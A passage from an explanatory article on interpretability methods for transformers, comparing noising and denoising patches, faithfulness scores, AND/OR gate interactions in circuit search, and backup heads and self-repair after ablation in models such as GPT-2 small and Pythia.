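A value above 1 under removal means that the model's preference flipped to another letter. Eight of the 1,600 heads account for most of the effect on both tests. The other patient's text favoured a different chapter by a median of 8.7 nats, or odds of about 6,000 to 1. The original margin had a median of 6.0 nats. On those medians, recovery has to reach roughly 0.6 before the transplanted letter becomes the favourite, so at 0.67 it is only narrowly ahead. The three best heads alone leave the other patient's letter well ahead.

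The row for 100 heads gives the strongest reason to run both tests. Removing the bottom hundred destroyed 1.57 of the margin, almost exactly as much as removing the top hundred, so by the removal results alone both sets would count as necessary. Transplanting the top hundred restored 0.96 of the choice, while transplanting the bottom hundred pushed the model slightly further away from it. Saha Roy's explanation is that a bottom set of that size includes heads with large effects everywhere in the text. Removing them damages this choice along with much else, but their outputs contain no information about which letter to write.

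The strength of the opposing evidence affects what a recovery score means. Saha Roy ran the same test at points where the model chose one code over a similar one it had mentioned earlier. Eight heads recovered 0.69 of that choice, similar to the result for chapter letters. However, on the receiving text the model favoured the other code by only 0.4 nats, or odds of about 3 to 2, so the heads only had to overcome a weak preference. Saha Roy also had to drop 29% of these cases because the model's preference barely differed between the two texts.

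The outputs of the transplanted heads also depend on a lot of earlier computation. Saha Roy looked for heads that act earlier, while the model is still reasoning about the patient, and found a different set, mostly in layers 12 to 23. Its top eight heads don't overlap with the top eight at the code itself. Removing the sixteen strongest of these earlier heads during the reasoning lowered the later letter's score by a median of 0.84 nats. In 99 of the 100 texts, the drop was larger than when random heads were removed. A knock-in at the code doesn't test these earlier heads, because the transplanted outputs already include their results. It shows only that the eight late heads account for most of the function at that point in the text.

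The heads are sufficient for the model's choices, but many of those choices are wrong. Measured against the codes that human coders assigned, the model had a micro-F1 score of 0.168, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Running a set of heads alone

A circuit-only run removes most of this help. The researcher gives the model the clean prompt and ablates everything outside a chosen set $C$. The set can be a large circuit or a single head, as when researchers keep only one induction head. A head in $C$ receives only what the other members of $C$ have computed, plus the replacement values.

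Faithfulness measures how closely the result matches the whole model $M$. If $m$ is the average score, the simplest version is the ratio $m(C)/m(M)$, and Wang and colleagues used this comparison, with the logit difference as the score, for their indirect object circuit. A more careful version, which appears in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), subtracts the score of a model with everything ablated, $m(\varnothing)$:

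$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the whole model has a logit difference of 3.5, the circuit 2.8 and the fully ablated model 1.4. The simple ratio gives 0.8 and the corrected one gives 0.67. The correction subtracts 1.4 from both the circuit's score and the whole model's, because the replacement values produce that much without the circuit.

Denoising every head in a circuit is an easier test than running the circuit alone. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* explains that when a researcher copies the circuit's clean outputs into a corrupted run, the whole clean model has helped to produce those outputs, including heads outside the circuit. Information from the clean prompt can therefore travel along connections that the circuit doesn't contain. Running the clean prompt and corrupting every connection outside the circuit prevents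 this. Ablating whole heads outside the circuit only partly prevents it, because the remaining heads can still read each other's outputs through connections that aren't part of the circuit.

The replacement values partly determine what the set of heads has to do. For example, Wang and colleagues' means over three-name sentences still indicate that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to find which one. With zeros, it has to supply both pieces of information, and the same heads may fail. Zeroing can also make a circuit look better than it is by removing components that work against the answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same one. It concludes that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation used to test it. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without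 the replacement values.

A faithfulness score of 1 can also be misleading, because some heads reduce the logit difference. If a model has two heads that each add 3 to the logit difference and a third that subtracts 3, the total is 3. A "circuit" consisting of one of the positive heads also produces 3, so its faithfulness is 1 even though it omits two of the three heads involved. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One partial remedy is to compare the full next-token probability distributions by their KL divergence, which is zero only if the two are identical. This penalises any departure from the original model, including those that help, but it also counts differences unrelated to the task.

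### A protein model with everything else removed

In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied all three kinds of test to one behaviour in ESM2-8M, a small transformer that predicts a hidden amino acid from the rest of a protein. Proteins typically begin with the amino acid methionine. When Jedryszek and Crook hid the first position, the model's top prediction was methionine for 57 of 63 test sequences.

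Zeroing the attention of layer 6 at the hidden position broke the prediction in 91% of sequences, while zeroing any other layer's attention or MLP did not cause widespread failure. Within layer 6, zeroing head L6H8 alone broke the prediction in about 65% of sequences, and zeroing the other heads had little effect. L6H8 attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the sequence and writes a vector that favours methionine. Together, the removal results and the head's behaviour appear to be enough to locate the function in L6H8.

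Jedryszek and Crook then zeroed everything at the hidden position except chosen heads. The model predicted methionine in 5% of sequences with only L6H8, 50% with only the early head L1H8, and 100% with both. These results reverse the order of importance from the removal test. L6H8 can find the start marker only if earlier heads have prepared its query, the vector that determines where it attends. When the researchers added the two heads' outputs without letting L1H8 feed into L6H8, the rate was 15%, so the 100% result depends on L6H8 using L1H8's output.

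Even in this run, the full model still processed every other position, including the start marker, which helped the pair a lot. When Jedryszek and Crook applied the ablation at all positions, the attention of layers 1 and 6 produced methionine in 0% of sequences. Restoring three early MLPs at the start marker raised the rate to 80.4%. That figure is hard to reconcile with a related experiment, in which the rate was 0% when the core MLPs worked only at the marker and 100% when they also worked at the hidden position. The attention layers left running may account for the difference. Whatever the reason, measured sufficiency ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which positions the researchers left alone. All these runs used zeros for the ablation, so some failures may come from inputs that the remaining parts never received in training.

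When the hidden amino acid was in the middle of a protein, the isolated circuit also predicted methionine 41% of the time, while the full model never did. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that other circuits normally outweigh it there. The circuit is therefore sufficient for predicting methionine at the start of a protein, but not for limiting that prediction to the start. Tests on first positions alone would have missed this, so a faithfulness test also needs inputs on which the behaviour should be absent.

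L6H8 did much better on the more generous test. Jedryszek and Crook took a clean run with the first position hidden and a corrupted run with an internal position hidden, and copied L6H8's query from the clean run into the corrupted one. The model then predicted methionine in 93% of cases. The copied query included everything the earlier heads had contributed to it, which L6H8 lacked when it ran alone and reached 5%.

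The researchers transplanted L6H8's output into artificial chains made of one repeated amino acid, where the model predicts that amino acid in place of methionine. The prediction did not change in any of the six kinds of chain. L6H8 probably supplies a similar signal in these chains already, and the repetition outweighs it. The failure therefore shows how strongly the repetition competes with L6H8's signal, but it is little evidence about whether L6H8 writes methionine. The same paper contains experiments that could be cited for and against L6H8's sufficiency.

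### Whether the injected activation takes a real route

Restoring or transplanting an activation puts the model in a state that it did not reach by itself, so the behaviour might then arise through a pathway that is never active in ordinary use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed how this can happen when a researcher copies only one direction of an activation vector and leaves the rest alone. A toy vector with two coordinates is enough to see it. The first coordinate is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, but no later component reads it. The second coordinate affects the answer, but it is 0 in both runs, so it is dormant. Copying the whole clean vector gives (4, 0), and the answer doesn't change. Now copy only the part along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The clean vector's component along $v$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patched vector is

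$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2, 2).$$

The second coordinate is now 2, a value it had in neither run, and the answer changes. The direction $v$ appears to carry the information, although the half of it that varies has no effect on the answer, and the half that does affect the answer is otherwise constant.

This also happens outside toy models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that directions found by training can activate dormant pathways in unmodified models on natural tasks, mostly through later attention. The inserted change is never longer than the natural difference between the two runs, so checking its size would not reveal the problem. The paper also notes that copying the whole state leaves the dormant part unchanged, which is good news for the tests above because they copy a head's entire output. When copying only part of a state, it is useful to run the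 whole-state patch too, since a larger effect from the part than from the whole is grounds for suspicion.

Restoring whole heads does not completely avoid this problem, because it can also arise between heads. Suppose heads $g$ and $h$ always have the same output, 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and a later block adds $|h - g|$ to the score for "Mary". The block adds nothing in either run. Restoring either head alone in the corrupted run makes their outputs differ, so the block adds 2 to the score, while restoring both adds nothing. A denoising sweep would therefore identify each head as sufficient because of a difference that never occurs in normal use.

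Researchers have three main replies, which address different parts of the worry. One is to use only activations and prompts of a kind that the model meets in practice. Some older work instead corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda found that on a factual recall task in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping in another real subject. On the Mary-and-John task, it made head 0.10, which normally helps, appear to hurt. Real prompts avoid this problem, but they don't rule out unnatural combinations, since each of the two values in the disagreement example is normal by itself.

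Another reply is to compare the chosen heads with random sets of the same size. Saha Roy transplanted random sets with the same inserted token, and they recovered at most 0.09 of the chapter choice, so transplanting alone can't explain the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) made the comparison for circuit-only runs and found that each of its 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of connections of equal size. Random sets are a weak baseline, though, because most heads contribute little to any one choice. Outperforming them shows that the selected heads are special, but not that their effect takes the usual route. A comparison with heads whose outputs are of similar size would be a harder test.

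The most direct reply is to measure internal quantities alongside the answer, as Heimersheim and Nanda suggest, such as how strongly a name mover attends to the right name. If restoring an early head works by the normal route, the name movers should attend in the patched run much as they do in the clean one. In the disagreement example, this check reveals the fault, because the block outputs 2 after the patch and 0 in the clean run. Path patching can also show which later component the effect depends on.

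Removing heads from the undisturbed run provides independent evidence of whether the model normally uses them. Saha Roy's top eight heads restored 0.67 of the choice when transplanted, and removing them from the run on the original text eliminated 0.62 of it. Blocking one head from attending to its usual part of the list removed 0.70 of its effect, while blocking matched other parts removed none. If the transplant had worked only through a dormant pathway, removing the eight heads would probably not have weakened the original choice. This argument applies only when removal does damage, and removing a head that the model normally uses may do none if another head can take its place.

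## Why the two tests disagree when heads combine

Suppose heads A and B write the numbers $a$ and $b$ to the residual stream, and neither reads the other's output. A later part of the model, the readout, computes the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from $a$ and $b$. Corruption sets a head's output to 0. The three readouts below all give 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, but patching affects them differently.

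| Readout | Clean values | Noising A | Denoising A | Noising A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-like: $\min(4,\, a+b)$ | $a = b = 4$ | 4 → 4 | 0 → 4 | 4 → 0 |
| Additive: $a + b$ | $a = b = 2$ | 4 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 4 → 0 |
| AND-like: $\min(a,\, b)$ | $a = b = 4$ | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

B behaves like A in every row. Noising one head at a time therefore misses both heads in the OR-like pair, and denoising one head at a time misses both heads in the AND-like pair. The two tests give the same result only for the additive pair. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry, although their paragraph on OR circuits twice uses "denoising" where it should use "noising". They suggest backup heads as a real OR-like case.

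The tests disagree because noising removes A while B is clean, whereas denoising restores A while B is corrupted. In the earlier notation for necessity, noising measures $N(A \mid \varnothing)$ and denoising measures $N(A \mid \{B\})$, so for these pairs denoising is equivalent to removing A after B has already been removed. In a model with many heads, noising leaves all the other heads clean and denoising leaves them all corrupted, so neither test covers cases where only some of them are corrupted.

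The size of the disagreement has a simple interpretation. Let $s_{10}$ be the score with A clean and B corrupted, and define $s_{11}$, $s_{01}$ and $s_{00}$ in the same way. Then

$$(s_{10} - s_{00}) - (s_{11} - s_{01}) = (s_{11} - s_{00}) - \big[(s_{11} - s_{01}) + (s_{11} - s_{10})\big].$$

If neither head reads the other's output, the gain from denoising A minus the loss from noising A equals what researchers call the interaction between the heads. The interaction is the loss from noising both heads minus the sum of the losses from noising each one alone. It is +4 for the OR-like pair, 0 for the additive pair and −4 for the AND-like pair.

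### Pearl's probabilities

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of modern causal inference, gave necessity and sufficiency separate definitions as probabilities. Let $X = 1$ mean that A's output is clean and $Y = 1$ that the behaviour occurs. Write $Y_{X=0}$ for the value $Y$ would have taken if someone had set $X$ to 0. The probabilities of necessity and of sufficiency are

$$PN = P(Y_{X=0} = 0 \mid X = 1,\, Y = 1)$$

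$$PS = P(Y_{X=1} = 1 \mid X = 0,\, Y = 0).$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the behaviour would have disappeared without A's clean output, given that A was clean and the behaviour occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that A's clean output would have produced the behaviour, given that A was corrupted and the behaviour was absent. Noising tests the first counterfactual, and denoising tests the second.

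In a patching experiment, both heads are clean on the clean prompt and corrupted on the corrupted prompt. Each head in the OR-like pair therefore has PN = 0 and PS = 1, while each head in the AND-like pair has PN = 1 and PS = 0.

Two of these four values are zero because the prompts switch both heads together. Suppose instead that B is clean with probability $q$, whatever the state of A. In the OR-like pair, removing A matters only when B is corrupted, so PN = $1 - q$. PS is still 1, because the behaviour is absent only when both heads are corrupted, and A's clean output then restores it. In the AND-like pair, PN is still 1, because the behaviour requires both heads. PS is $q$, because A's clean output helps only if B is also clean. With $q = 0.5$, both zeros would become 0.5, but the ones would stay the same because they come from the way the heads combine.

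### Redundancy created by the metric

Pearl's definitions need a yes-or-no outcome, so the researcher has to decide how large a logit difference counts as the behaviour. This choice can change the apparent relation between two heads. The table applies four metrics to the additive pair, in which each head always adds 2. The last metric is the probability of "Mary" when only the two names are considered, which is 0.50, 0.88 or 0.98 when the logit difference is 0, 2 or 4.

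| Metric | Loss from noising A | Gain from denoising A | Loss from noising both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Right answer (difference above 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Confident answer (difference above 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 | +0.28 |

If we count only correct answers, the additive pair of heads can't be distinguished from an OR gate, because either head alone gives half the margin, which is still enough for the model to answer "Mary". If we require more than half the margin, the pair can't be distinguished from an AND gate, even though the heads are doing the same thing in both cases.

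Probability is a less sharply nonlinear metric, but it still creates an interaction between heads. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. This is one reason they trust the logit difference most, although even the logit difference is only approximately additive because the final LayerNorm rescales its input.

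When three heads contribute, both tests can miss all of them if the metric is accuracy. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3 and each head adds 2 when clean, which brings the clean run to 3. Noising one head leaves a difference of 1, so the model still outputs "Mary". Denoising one head gives −1, so it still outputs "John". Measured by accuracy, no single head has an effect in either test, although the three together account for the whole change. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn of the opposite error, in which measuring accuracy attributes the whole effect to one contributor that happens to push the model over the threshold.

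Therefore, if accuracy stays high when either of two heads is removed, that is weak evidence that the heads are redundant. The evidence is much stronger if the logit difference also barely changes.

### What the sign of an interaction means

The sign of the interaction roughly indicates how two heads are related. If they are substitutes, removing both does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, because removing one does little damage while the other is in place. If they depend on each other, removing both does less damage than that sum, because removing the first already destroys what removing the second would have.

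Serial partners are the most common example of dependence. Suppose B copies whatever A writes and the readout is $b$, with a clean value of 4. Removing either head or both lowers the score by 4, so the interaction is −4, the same as for the AND-like pair. Denoising distinguishes the two cases. Restoring A in the corrupted run recovers the full score because B copies A's clean output, whereas restoring one member of the AND-like pair has no effect on the score. The equation above doesn't apply to the serial pair because B's output changes when A's does.

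"Redundancy" is a misleading label for a negative interaction here, in which removing B has no further effect once A is gone. Each serial head depends on the other, and the model requires both. If the heads were redundant, removing B would have no effect while A was present and a large effect once A was gone.

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer to tell whether a jet, a narrow spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark. The layers they studied have 16 heads. Zeroing head L0H1 (layer 0, head 1) lowered the model's score for top-quark jets by 1.49, and zeroing L1H3 lowered it by 1.47. If zeroing both lowered the score by less than 2.96, the sum of the two drops, one might conclude that the heads partly duplicate each other.

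Other results in the study suggest that L0H1 feeds L1H3. When Rai and Ganguly restored L0H1's clean output in a corrupted run, L1H3's output changed substantially. They also ran the model with only a few heads and added others one at a time, measuring AUC, the chance that a random top-quark jet gets a higher score than a random background jet. L1H3, the fifth head, raised AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, much more than any of the three heads added between L0H1 and L1H3 did. Rai and Ganguly conclude that L1H3 works only when earlier heads supply its input. A low joint loss would then reflect L1H3's dependence on L0H1, so it would be wrong to call the pair redundant.

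The dependence is probably only partial, or at least mostly one-way. L0H1 alone kept 88.6% of the full model's AUC. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, that is about 77% of the model's advantage over chance, so L0H1 can do a lot without L1H3. Adding L1H3 to a set without L0H1 would test the claim about L1H3 more directly.

Rai and Ganguly describe the model as "somewhat redundant" because several different sets of six heads can sustain most of its performance. They tested 200 random sets of six heads with the rest zeroed, and eight matched or beat the AUC of 0.953 from the six heads they had selected. The average random set reached only 0.869, which shows that many sets cannot sustain that performance.

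A positive interaction does not prove substitution either. In the earlier case where head C cancels A, removing A alone or both heads leaves the score unchanged, while removing C alone raises it by 2. The joint loss therefore exceeds the sum of the single losses by 2, even though C could never perform A's function. The negative loss from removing C is a sign of cancellation rather than substitution.

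In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) looked for a rule that would predict the sign of the interaction from the effects of removing each component alone, and found none. The interaction depends on how much of the change from the first removal reaches the second component and how the second component responds, neither of which can be read from the separate ablations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 336 heads, Khemais tested a head in layer 19 and an MLP in layer 22 on a version of the Mary-and-John task with the names Sarah and Tom. Each removal lowered the logit difference, and removing both lowered it by 0.117 less than the sum of the separate reductions. Components acting in series would be expected to show this sign, although the shortfall is only about 7% of the sum.

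Khemais found larger departures from additivity in small transformers trained on an artificial task. When Khemais removed components from several layers at once, the effect differed from the sum of the layer-by-layer effects by a median of 0.59 logits. With more than two heads, triples and larger groups also interact, which matters for judging whole sets of heads.

### Automated searches and OR gates

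Researchers rarely test every pair of heads by hand. They often use programs that search for a circuit, and the same asymmetry affects what these programs find. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, a widely used program of this kind. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each component, it replaces the incoming connections with their corrupted values one at a time and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original. If the shift is below a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

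They tested ACDC on a toy transformer with one layer and two heads, each of which outputs 1. The MLP combines the heads' outputs $x$ and $y$ as

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x - y).$$

In a model with two heads, the output might equal 1 if either head outputs 1, and 0 if both output 0. When both heads output 1, ACDC sets the first to 0 and removes it because the model's output doesn't change. It then sets the second to 0 and keeps it because the model's output falls from 1 to 0. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two heads, and the search order determines which.

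Two other methods also failed on this model. Subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, found one of the heads and added several irrelevant components. A method that ranks heads by gradients, adapted from the 2019 pruning study by Michel and colleagues, found neither head. When both heads output 1, a small change in either leaves the maximum in the formula at 0, so the gradient is zero for both.

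Search order also affected ACDC's results on a real task. Conmy and colleagues got better circuits for continuing repeated text in a two-layer language model when ACDC considered the heads in increasing numerical order. They don't attribute this to OR gates, and other dependencies between heads could also cause it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They classify the connections into a component by how those connections combine:

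- In an AND gate, the receiving component is active only if every sender is present.
- In an OR gate, it is active if at least one sender is present.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender adds its own contribution.

Chen and colleagues show that noising and denoising can both recover every connection in ADDER gates, but only noising can do so in AND gates and only denoising in OR gates. A search that removes connections permanently, as ACDC does, still finds one connection of a gate that its test can't fully recover. A gradient method finds none, because it estimates each connection's effect with all the others in place.

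They also claim that any circuit is a combination of these three gates, but the block described in the previous section is a counterexample. It computes $|h - g|$, so it responds only when its two inputs differ. No combination of the three gates can do this, because an extra sender never reduces the response of any of them.

The researchers address this by searching in both directions. Their combined version of ACDC adds the shifts in prediction from noising and denoising a connection, and keeps the connection if the total exceeds the threshold. To identify the gates, they compare a circuit found by noising with one found by denoising. They classify connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

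These labels depend partly on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain additive connections that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and the method will label them AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give the two circuits the same number of connections. This choice is practical but may be wrong, since a model with many OR gates and few AND gates would have circuits of different sizes.

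A separate check in GPT-2 small supports the labels. On the Mary-and-John task, the researchers removed one or two connections into the same component. For the supposed AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

They also ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. If a noising search picks one member of each OR gate arbitrarily, its circuits should vary more than those from the combined search. The table shows how many more connections differed, on average, when the search used noising alone. EAP is a gradient method, and EdgePruning learns which connections to keep.

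| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The differences are all in the predicted direction. They are smallest for EAP, which makes sense if EAP finds no OR connections and so involves no arbitrary choice. The difference for EdgePruning could simply come from averaging, because its combined version averages two separately learned sets of values, which reduces random variation whatever the gates are. These are also differences between two averages, so it is hard to say how much of the total variation disappeared.

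The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising circuits, and better than the denoising ones. Deleting a combined circuit from the model did more damage than deleting a noising circuit of the same size, as expected if the combined circuit contained more of the substitutes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is mainly theoretical so far.

The gates found in GPT-2 small are plausible. The senders in an OR gate almost always had the same function, as when several induction heads fed one of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. AND gates usually joined different functions. For example, an induction head needed input both from a head that detects repeated words and from one that tracks the previous word. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds, and the three name movers combined in this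 way. If this is typical, noising and denoising should agree about most of a circuit's effect, but one task in one old model is weak evidence that it is.

### Disagreements measured in trained models

Published comparisons are usually between ablation and denoising, which can disagree even when heads don't interact. Khemais explains why. Suppose a head contributes $c_A$ to the logit difference on prompt A and $c_B$ on prompt B, and no later component responds to it. Patching its output from A into the run on B changes the logit difference by $c_A - c_B$, which depends on the head's contributions on both prompts. Zeroing its output in the run on B changes the logit difference by $-c_B$, which depends only on its contribution on B.

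A head that contributes 5 on both prompts has a patching effect of 0 and an ablation effect of −5. Both numbers are correct, and they differ even though no other head is involved. Noising and denoising on the same pair of prompts both measure the contrast between the prompts, so comparing them is a cleaner way to detect interactions between heads.

Khemais measured the gap between the two tests on five versions of the Mary-and-John task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each pair of names, a search selected at most six heads or MLPs whose clean outputs best restored the answer in a corrupted run. Khemais then zeroed the same components in the clean run. The gap in the table is the absolute difference between the share of the answer restored by patching and the effect of zeroing. The last column shows the difference between the model's scores on the two prompts after the components are zeroed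 in both runs, as a share of the original difference.

| Names | Restored by patching | Gap between patching and ablation | Difference between prompts left after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.245 |
| Alice/Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.224 |
| Sarah/Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.168 |
| Anna/Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.761 |
| Lucy/Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.396 |

The gap between the two methods ranges from 0.224 to 0.852, so they never came close to agreeing. The gap is measured for whole sets of components, and it includes both the difference between contrast and level and any interactions among the components.

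The last column helps to separate the two. Once the chosen components output zero on both prompts, any remaining difference must come from the rest of the model. If contributions added up, zeroing components that restored the whole answer would remove the whole difference. For Anna and Mike, the six components restored the whole answer, yet 76% of the difference remained after zeroing them. In the other four cases, more of the difference also remained than addition would predict, though the excess was smaller. This suggests that other parts of the model can distinguish the names when the chosen ones are zeroed. Zeroing may also have changed the difference by disturbing later layers, and the measure ignores sign, so the test is worth repeating with noising.

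*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the layer where a head is most necessary differs from the layer where it best restores the prediction. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that predicts missing values in a table from the rows where the value is known. The part studied has 18 layers with three heads each. On an artificial task in which the target is $a \cdot b + c$, ablating "Head 2" had its largest effect in layer 0, at 0.076 standard deviations, while patching it had its largest effect in layer 6, at 0.228 standard deviations.

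Head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 6 are different heads with their own weights, so ablation and patching pick out different heads here. The layer-0 head, which ablation picks out, could be part of an AND gate, in which case the model needs it but restoring it alone achieves little. The layer-6 head, which patching picks out, could have substitutes that make it unnecessary, or its clean output could carry results from earlier layers, as restored outputs generally do. The tests may also disagree because patching depends on how a head's output differs between two prompts, while ablation depends on its whole output on one prompt. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations.

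On a second task with 50 input columns, the largest effect of ablating Head 2 moved from layer 0 to layer 16, where it was 0.074σ. Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute the shift to the harder task. But ablating the layer-0 head still had an effect of 0.066σ on this task, so the apparent move across 16 layers comes from two heads with similar effects swapping rank.

The jet-tagging model seems to provide the most striking disagreement. L0H1 and L1H3 did almost equal damage when zeroed, but Rai and Ganguly report patching scores of +4.25 and −2.48 for them, on a scale where 1 means full recovery. The formula divides each patching effect by the difference between the model's average score in the clean run (0.021) and in the corrupted run (0.089), which is only −0.068. Patching shifted the average score by only about −0.29 for L0H1 and +0.17 for L1H3. By comparison, the average scores for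 top-quark and background jets differ by about 6 late in the model.

The opposite signs may be real, since they persisted when Rai and Ganguly corrupted the data by swapping whole jets. But the claim that L0H1 alone restores more than the entire signal depends on dividing by a number close to zero. A patching score is useful only if the clean and corrupted runs differ clearly.

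## Backup heads and self-repair after ablation

The standard example of heads that can replace one another comes from GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found it while checking whether they had missed any heads that write the answer on the Mary-and-John task.

### Knocking out the name movers

They found those heads by path patching each head's direct connection to the output, using replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it, so those two heads normally lower the right name's logit relative to the other name's.

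The three helpful heads are the name movers, which attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then mean-ablated all three at once, which caused the drop of only 5% mentioned earlier. With the name movers still ablated, they repeated the path patching and found that heads with a slight positive effect before the ablation were now the main contributors. They classed eight of these heads as "backup name movers". They required an effect above 2%, a cut-off they described as arbitrary, and left out heads that already had another role in the circuit.

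Before the knockout, the eight heads behaved quite differently from one another.

| Heads | Behaviour in the intact model |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it, much as the name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to both names and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and favours "John" |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and favours "John" |

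Only the four heads in the top row look like spare name movers. Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have changed their output in response to the knockout, because their inputs stayed the same. All three name movers are in layer 9 or later, and heads in the same layer run in parallel. If the measured effect of 9.0 and 9.7 grew, the cause must be later in the model, in the MLPs or the final rescaling. They are poor examples of backup heads in the strict sense, meaning heads that do much more once the usual heads are gone.

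Whether a head counts as a backup also depends on the prompts. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the heads that serve as backups on Mary-and-John sentences sometimes act as ordinary name movers, even when nothing has been ablated.

The two heads that push against the right name also became less negative after the knockout, and 10.7 became slightly helpful. The 95% of the logit difference that remained therefore had at least two sources, only one of which involves heads that copy "Mary".

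A sweep over single heads would largely have missed the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's other 141 heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup 60% of the time, against 50% for a random order. When the paper instead ranked the heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were ablated, the figure rose to 94%. The improvement is partly built in, because Wang and colleagues had picked the eight backups by their effect after the same ablation. The 60% is more informative because it measures how poorly the usual sweep identifies these heads.

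### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

The first term is the ablation's total effect on the correct token's logit, and the second is the change in the head's own direct contribution. In their earlier example, this gives $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The formula measures the size of the response but does not identify its source. The result can also be negative for a helpful head when the ablation makes later components perform worse, an effect Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

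McGrath and colleagues had earlier measured the response layer by layer. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Their score was the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For each prompt they measured the direct effect of every layer, replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts (15 in turn), and measured the direct effects again. The compensatory effect is the total change in the layers after the ablated one:

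$$CE = \sum_{l \,\in\, \text{later layers}} \big[DE_{\text{ablated}}(l) - DE(l)\big],$$

where the sum covers both attention layers and MLPs.

"The Hydra Effect" describes an example in which attention layer 18 was ablated. Most later attention layers contributed as much as before, but the contribution of layer 20 grew substantially. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. After ablations at middle layers, later attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, ablating any layer past the thirteenth still did some damage because the restoration was incomplete.

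The study's other well-known number, 92%, is the share of variance in the compensatory effect at layer 23 that the direct effect explains. It means that the response at this layer is very regular from prompt to prompt, not that the model recovered 92% of what it lost.

The type of response also changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, changes in later attention layers played the larger part. By layer 22, the MLP response was more predictive. At layer 23, where the "Hydra effect" was most regular, almost all of the response came from MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit and now lowered it less, rather than from other components taking over the ablated layer's role.

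Factual prompts are a narrow range of inputs, and ablating an entire attention layer removes many heads at once. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in models including Pythia-1B, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They used a million tokens of The Pile, the general text collection on which Pythia-1B was trained. For each head, they averaged the self-repair after its ablation over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, and ablating them usually still lowered the correct token's logit.

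Repair was also very noisy. For the same head in Pythia-410M, repair might offset almost none of the direct effect on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case removing the head helped the model. L20H14 (layer 20, head 14) has sizeable direct effects, but their size on a given token did not clearly correlate with the damage from ablation. A rule such as "later layers restore 70%" therefore does not fit this evidence.

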